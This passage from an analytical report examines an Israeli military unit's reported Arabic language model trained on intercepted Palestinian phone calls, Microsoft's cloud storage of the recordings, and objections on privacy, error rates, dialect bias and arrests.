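In August 2025, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, another joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, gave more detail about Unit 8200's recordings. It drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Previously, the unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians whom it defined as suspects. After its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, engineers from both organisations built a separate area for the unit on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, where it could store the calls of millions of people. Several Israeli sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

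By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit's archive had helped the army plan lethal air strikes in Gaza and often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Others said it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. An officer who had recently served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse.

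A store of this size could easily have supplied the model's training data. At about 8,000 words per hour of talk, 200 million hours would contain 1.6 trillion words. A source put the model's training data at 100 billion words, so even if all of it were recorded speech, Unit 8200 would need to transcribe only about 6% of the store. At a million calls an hour, the unit could collect 200 million calls in little more than eight days. The supply of recordings therefore probably did not limit the project, though the work of turning them into usable text may have.

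No published evidence shows that the army trained the model on the Azure archive, and the August investigation does not mention the model. The archive and the training data probably share some calls, because the same unit assembled both, the material is of the same kind, and the dates overlap: work on the cloud project was well under way by early 2022, and the model was in training in 2024. This is still a guess, and even if it is right, the training may not have taken place on Microsoft's computers. The unit could have copied transcripts to its own closed network, which is where Goshen said a security agency has to run its AI.

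Microsoft opened a review after the investigation came out. On 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including evidence that the Israeli Defence Ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft had therefore "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions held by a unit in the ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Smith did not name the unit, but sources familiar with the decision identified it as Unit 8200, according to an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* (2025).

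The army had denied the story in August, stating that Microsoft was not working with it on "the storage or processing of data" and never had been. That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its own business records. Microsoft says it does not access customers' content in such investigations, so it did not look at the stored files. It could therefore confirm that the ministry was using storage and AI services, but not whether any of the recordings had gone into a language model.

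In June 2026 Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, with the same factual findings. The company still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI, including language translation. Microsoft also cited press reports that the ministry planned to move the disputed data to a competitor's cloud. If the Arabic model runs on Unit 8200's own network, the cut-off would not have stopped analysts from using it. If the unit had been transcribing calls on Azure, the cut-off could have slowed the preparation of new training data, at least until the recordings were available elsewhere.

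## Objections since 2025: privacy, error, bias and arrests

The objections to Unit 8200's model are largely separate, so answering one may not answer the others. Eliminating the model's errors would not change the fact that it was trained on people's private phone calls, and a model trained only on newspapers could still contribute to a wrongful imprisonment. Most of the objections date from the March 2025 investigation. The army's fullest public replies, in September and October 2026, were about air strikes.

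### Privacy

Zach Campbell, a senior technology researcher at Human Rights Watch, told +972 Magazine that the training data was highly personal and "taken from people who are not suspected of any crime". He said the army was using it to train a tool that could later help establish suspicion. Nadim Nashif, who directs the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, called this a grave and continuous violation of Palestinians' rights and said Israel was treating them as laboratory subjects.

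Both men object to training the model on intercepted calls as well as to the eavesdropping itself. If the army records a call, looks for signs of an attack and finds none, it has no further security reason to keep the recording. Training gives it one, because the model has to be built from ordinary conversation. Training also makes deletion harder, since engineers can erase a recording but can't easily remove what a trained model has learned from it.

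Intelligence sources had said that the unit typically keeps calls on Microsoft's cloud for about a month, or longer when needed. Sarah Fathallah, who studies AI ethics at Cambridge, questions this in "Captive Voices", her chapter of *Digital Domination* (Al-Khatib, Bishara and colleagues, published by 7amleh and Birzeit University, June 2026). She suggests that the amount of training data points to much longer storage. The amount alone is weak evidence, because at its goal of a million calls an hour the unit could collect that much in little more than a week. Sayedoff's stated aim of using all the Arabic data Israel has ever had is better evidence for her point.

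Fathallah's chapter is based on public reports, and its account of the model relies on the same journalism as other accounts. It is more useful on how surveillance affects people. She cites a hospital administrator in Gaza who avoids phoning his brother because his brother might ask whether anyone has fired rockets nearby, and someone listening in might misread the question. He was describing surveillance in general, but a model trained on everybody's calls gives people another reason to watch what they say.

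The legal position is contested. Israel ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1991, and Article 17 prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, home or correspondence. Israel maintains that the Covenant does not bind it in the West Bank and Gaza, a view the International Court of Justice rejected in advisory opinions in 2004 and 2024. The law of occupation also gives an army considerable powers. The Hague Regulations of 1907 make it responsible for public order and safety. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 allows the "measures of control and security" that a war makes necessary, but also requires respect for people's honour and family rights. Israel disputes that the Convention formally applies to these territories, though it says it observes the humanitarian provisions.

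None of these texts mentions bulk interception or training a language model. A lawyer for the army could point out that other democracies intercept communications in bulk, and that the European Court of Human Rights accepted this in principle in 2021, in a case against Britain. The court has no authority over Israel, and it also required independent authorisation and continuing supervision. The army has not described any such check on its collection of Palestinian calls.

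The legal complaints have targeted companies. Fathallah reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft over the stored calls. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that human rights laws in France and Germany could lead to orders restricting cloud services. Such cases might make storing data abroad riskier for the army, but they could hardly affect a model running on the army's own network in Israel.

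The best reply to the privacy objection is that the intelligence saves lives, as some of the unit's officers say of its archive. Hadas Lorber, a former senior director at Israel's National Security Council who now heads an institute for responsible AI, told the New York Times in April 2025 that wartime AI had given Israel critical advantages in combat. She also wanted checks and balances, with people making the final decisions. Her argument supports military AI in general, but to justify this training data, the army would also have to show that it needed ordinary people's calls and that alternatives such as recordings from paid volunteers would not have been enough. Volunteers could not supply 100 billion words, but adapting an existing model to a dialect may take far fewer.

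### Error

Ori Goshen of AI21 Labs conceded to +972 Magazine that blind reliance on language models could lead to mistakes, because they are probabilistic and "often, the answer makes no sense". His company sells such models, so he had little reason to exaggerate the problem. A fluent, plausible hallucination is more dangerous than a nonsensical answer because it is harder to recognize as false.

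Facts about private individuals are especially difficult for language models to get right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that, after the first stage of training, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts will tend to be at least as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most tests reward guessing. Much of what an analyst wants to know about one man, such as where he was last Tuesday, would appear in the data once or not at all. Retrieval helps only if the record it finds is correct.

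Records can contain errors before they reach the model. Fathallah recounts a case, first reported by the Associated Press, in which an Israeli translation tool confused the Arabic for "payment" with the grip on a grenade launcher and nearly put people on a target list. The model was not involved, but a chatbot working from that translation would repeat the mistake in good Hebrew, and its answer would look like a correct one.

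Campbell also worried that the people who use these tools usually did not build them, and so tend to trust them more. An analyst who trusts the answer is less likely to open the transcript. How much damage this does depends on how rare real threats are. In an invented example, 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 are real threats, and a tool catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

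| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,900 | 89,100 | 99,000 |
| Total | 10,800 | 89,200 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,800 people flagged, or 8.3%, are threats. Even if analysts review the list carefully, keeping all 900 threats and clearing nine out of ten of the others, 990 people remain wrongly flagged, more than the number of real threats.

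The same tool does much better when there is already good reason to suspect the people it assesses. Among 1,000 people of whom half are threats, it would flag 450 correctly and 50 wrongly. How analysts use the chatbot therefore matters a great deal. Goshen's preferred use, answering an officer's questions about particular people, could resemble this case if the officer has sound reasons for asking. Using a model to generate lists of suspects from a whole population, which he also thought possible, would resemble the earlier example.

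Lavender, an earlier program, had a reported error rate of 10%. According to +972 Magazine, the army used it during the Gaza war to generate a "kill list" of tens of thousands of Palestinians who had characteristics that Lavender had learned to associate with membership of a militant group. The program scored people, and anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. The army then bombed many of them, usually at home with their families. Sources told the magazine that human oversight was a "rubber stamp" and that soldiers treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision".

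According to the magazine's original report in April 2024, the 10% came from a manual check of several hundred people Lavender had selected, about one in ten of whom were not affiliated with Hamas. The figure is therefore the share of selected people who were wrongly selected. In the invented example that share is about 92%, and to bring it down to 10% the tool could wrongly flag only 100 of the 99,000 people who are not threats. Even at 10%, a list of tens of thousands would include thousands of people wrongly selected. Nobody has reported that Lavender used the Arabic model, so Lavender's record is evidence about how soldiers treat a machine's suggestions, not about the Arabic model's accuracy.

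The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account of Lavender. In a reply to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to check independently that each target meets the relevant definitions. In another statement, it described Lavender as a tool that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence and focus on relevant information.

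Such a tool could still lead to bad decisions if the review is shallow. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses claims that checks lasted under a minute. It lists likely reasons, including pressure to produce targets, tired analysts and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. Pressure and tiredness would affect the checking of a chatbot's answers in much the same way, however good the model was.

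Still, the analysts and keyword searches that the army would otherwise rely on also make mistakes, so the model should be judged against them. In a statement to the Washington Post, carried by the NZ Herald, the army said its AI tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. That is possible, since an officer who can find ten relevant records instead of two may well reach a better judgement. But the army gave no error rates from before or after it introduced the tools. Brianna Rosen told +972 Magazine that AI could reveal threats people would miss, but that it also risked "drawing false connections and faulty conclusions". Former British and American security officials told the magazine that Israel was taking greater risks than their own countries in using AI for intelligence analysis.

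### Bias

A biased model would make more errors about some people than others. Davies and Abraham reported experts' warnings that systems like this one can make existing biases worse. The most obvious way is through the army's choice of whose calls to keep. If engineers trained the model on recordings from before the move to Microsoft's cloud, when Unit 8200 had room to store only suspects' calls, the training data contained a disproportionate amount of speech from people the army already distrusted, including their slang and the names of their villages.

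The records the chatbot searches could have a similar effect, even with a neutral model. Suppose one call in 100, chosen at random, contains a phrase that sounds suspicious out of context. The army has 40 recorded calls from one man and 400 from his cousin, whom it once arrested by mistake. The chance of at least one suspicious-sounding call is about 33% for the first man (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) and about 98% for the cousin (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰). The two men talk the same way, but an analyst who asks about the cousin will almost certainly find something. If that leads to another arrest and closer monitoring, the next search will find even more.

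Dialect is another possible cause. The PolySpeech-100 results show that speech recognisers do worse on some varieties of Arabic than on others, so people from certain places may have more errors in their transcripts. A model may also judge speakers by how they talk. Hofmann and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) asked language models to decide imaginary criminal cases in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted in about 69% of cases when the text was in African American English and about 62% when it was in standard American English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) reports that every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits, and that this carried over into the models' decisions about them.

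No published study has run this kind of test on Palestinian Arabic, and no test of Unit 8200's model is public. The results for English and German may not carry over, because those models learned from a public internet full of stereotypes about dialect speakers, while Unit 8200's model learned at least partly from the speakers' own communications. This may reduce one bias, since a model trained on the dialect should misread its speakers less often. Human translators have prejudices too. But the unit's engineers presumably also had to train the model on examples of useful answers, and if those came from old intelligence reports, the model would have learned whom previous analysts found suspicious.

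The army could check for much of this with little effort. Engineers could give the chatbot the same message in the speech of Hebron, Nablus and Gaza and compare the answers, or ask it about people the army had investigated and cleared.

### Arrests

Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in the West Bank they were more worried about the number of arrests AI makes possible, when a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, than about accuracy. One said the only reason for the arrests is sometimes that a division commander wants 100 a month in his area.

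If the commander has already fixed the number of arrests, a better tool may change only who goes to prison. With the 10,800 names from the invented example, he could make 100 arrests a month for nine years. An accurate tool might then do some good by putting the real threats at the top of the list. But if the army made fewer arrests because it lacked names or anything to put in a file, a tool that supplies both will increase the total. The sources' claim that the smaller language models had already made arrests more frequent suggests that this happens at least some of the time. So does an officer's account that the army searched its archive for an excuse when it lacked a good reason to arrest someone.

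The evidence about arrests is thin. The remark about 100 arrests comes from one anonymous source, who did not name the commander, and nobody has linked an arrest to the model itself. Fathallah goes further than the sources did when she writes that reducing error rates "may not be of concern to Israel at all". The sources said that scale was the more urgent problem, but an army could believe that and still want accurate tools. The army's spokesperson told the magazine that professionals lead a rigorous process "to ensure maximum accuracy". That answers a charge of carelessness but doesn't address a low threshold for detention, since a man could still be imprisoned for six months because of an accurate transcript of him cursing the soldiers at a checkpoint.

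The army has since described its human review in more detail, but only for air strikes. It was responding to *Naza* (a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage), a documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor that premiered in Venice in September 2026. Al-Monitor's *In their words* (2026) reports that 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence witnesses describe in the film how the army combined mass surveillance of Gaza with AI to choose people to kill. Abraham also co-reported the March 2025 investigation, so the film adds witnesses but not confirmation from a separate newsroom.

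Security officials told בן קימון that the army uses various algorithms for "incrimination", its term for establishing that someone or something is a legitimate target. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier denial that it uses AI to identify operatives, unless the army distinguishes between identifying a person and helping an analyst do so. The officials said that every case involves at least two people, an intelligence officer who approves the target and a commander in the Operations Directorate who then approves it for attack, subject to the rules on fire at the time. Air force and legal officers also take part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* (2026).

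In its formal response, reported in i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the army said that AI does not determine whether a person is a target or whether to strike. It added that the film's witnesses generally described only the early, intelligence-gathering part of the process. A military official had earlier told i24NEWS that targeting has seven stages and that the witnesses all served in the first. If so, they may not have known what happened to a name after they passed it on. But they would have known how much it had been checked by then, and officers at later stages may rely on that work. The army wrote its response without a copy of the film, using public reporting and an account from a representative who had attended a screening.

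The army has not published a similar list of steps for West Bank arrests, in which a patrol may need only a name to take a person from their bed. It would probably point to the courts, where a military judge reviews each administrative detention order and can see secret evidence that the detainee cannot. This review is a real safeguard against invented accusations, but the judge can catch a mistranslated call only if the file includes the recording or the original Arabic.
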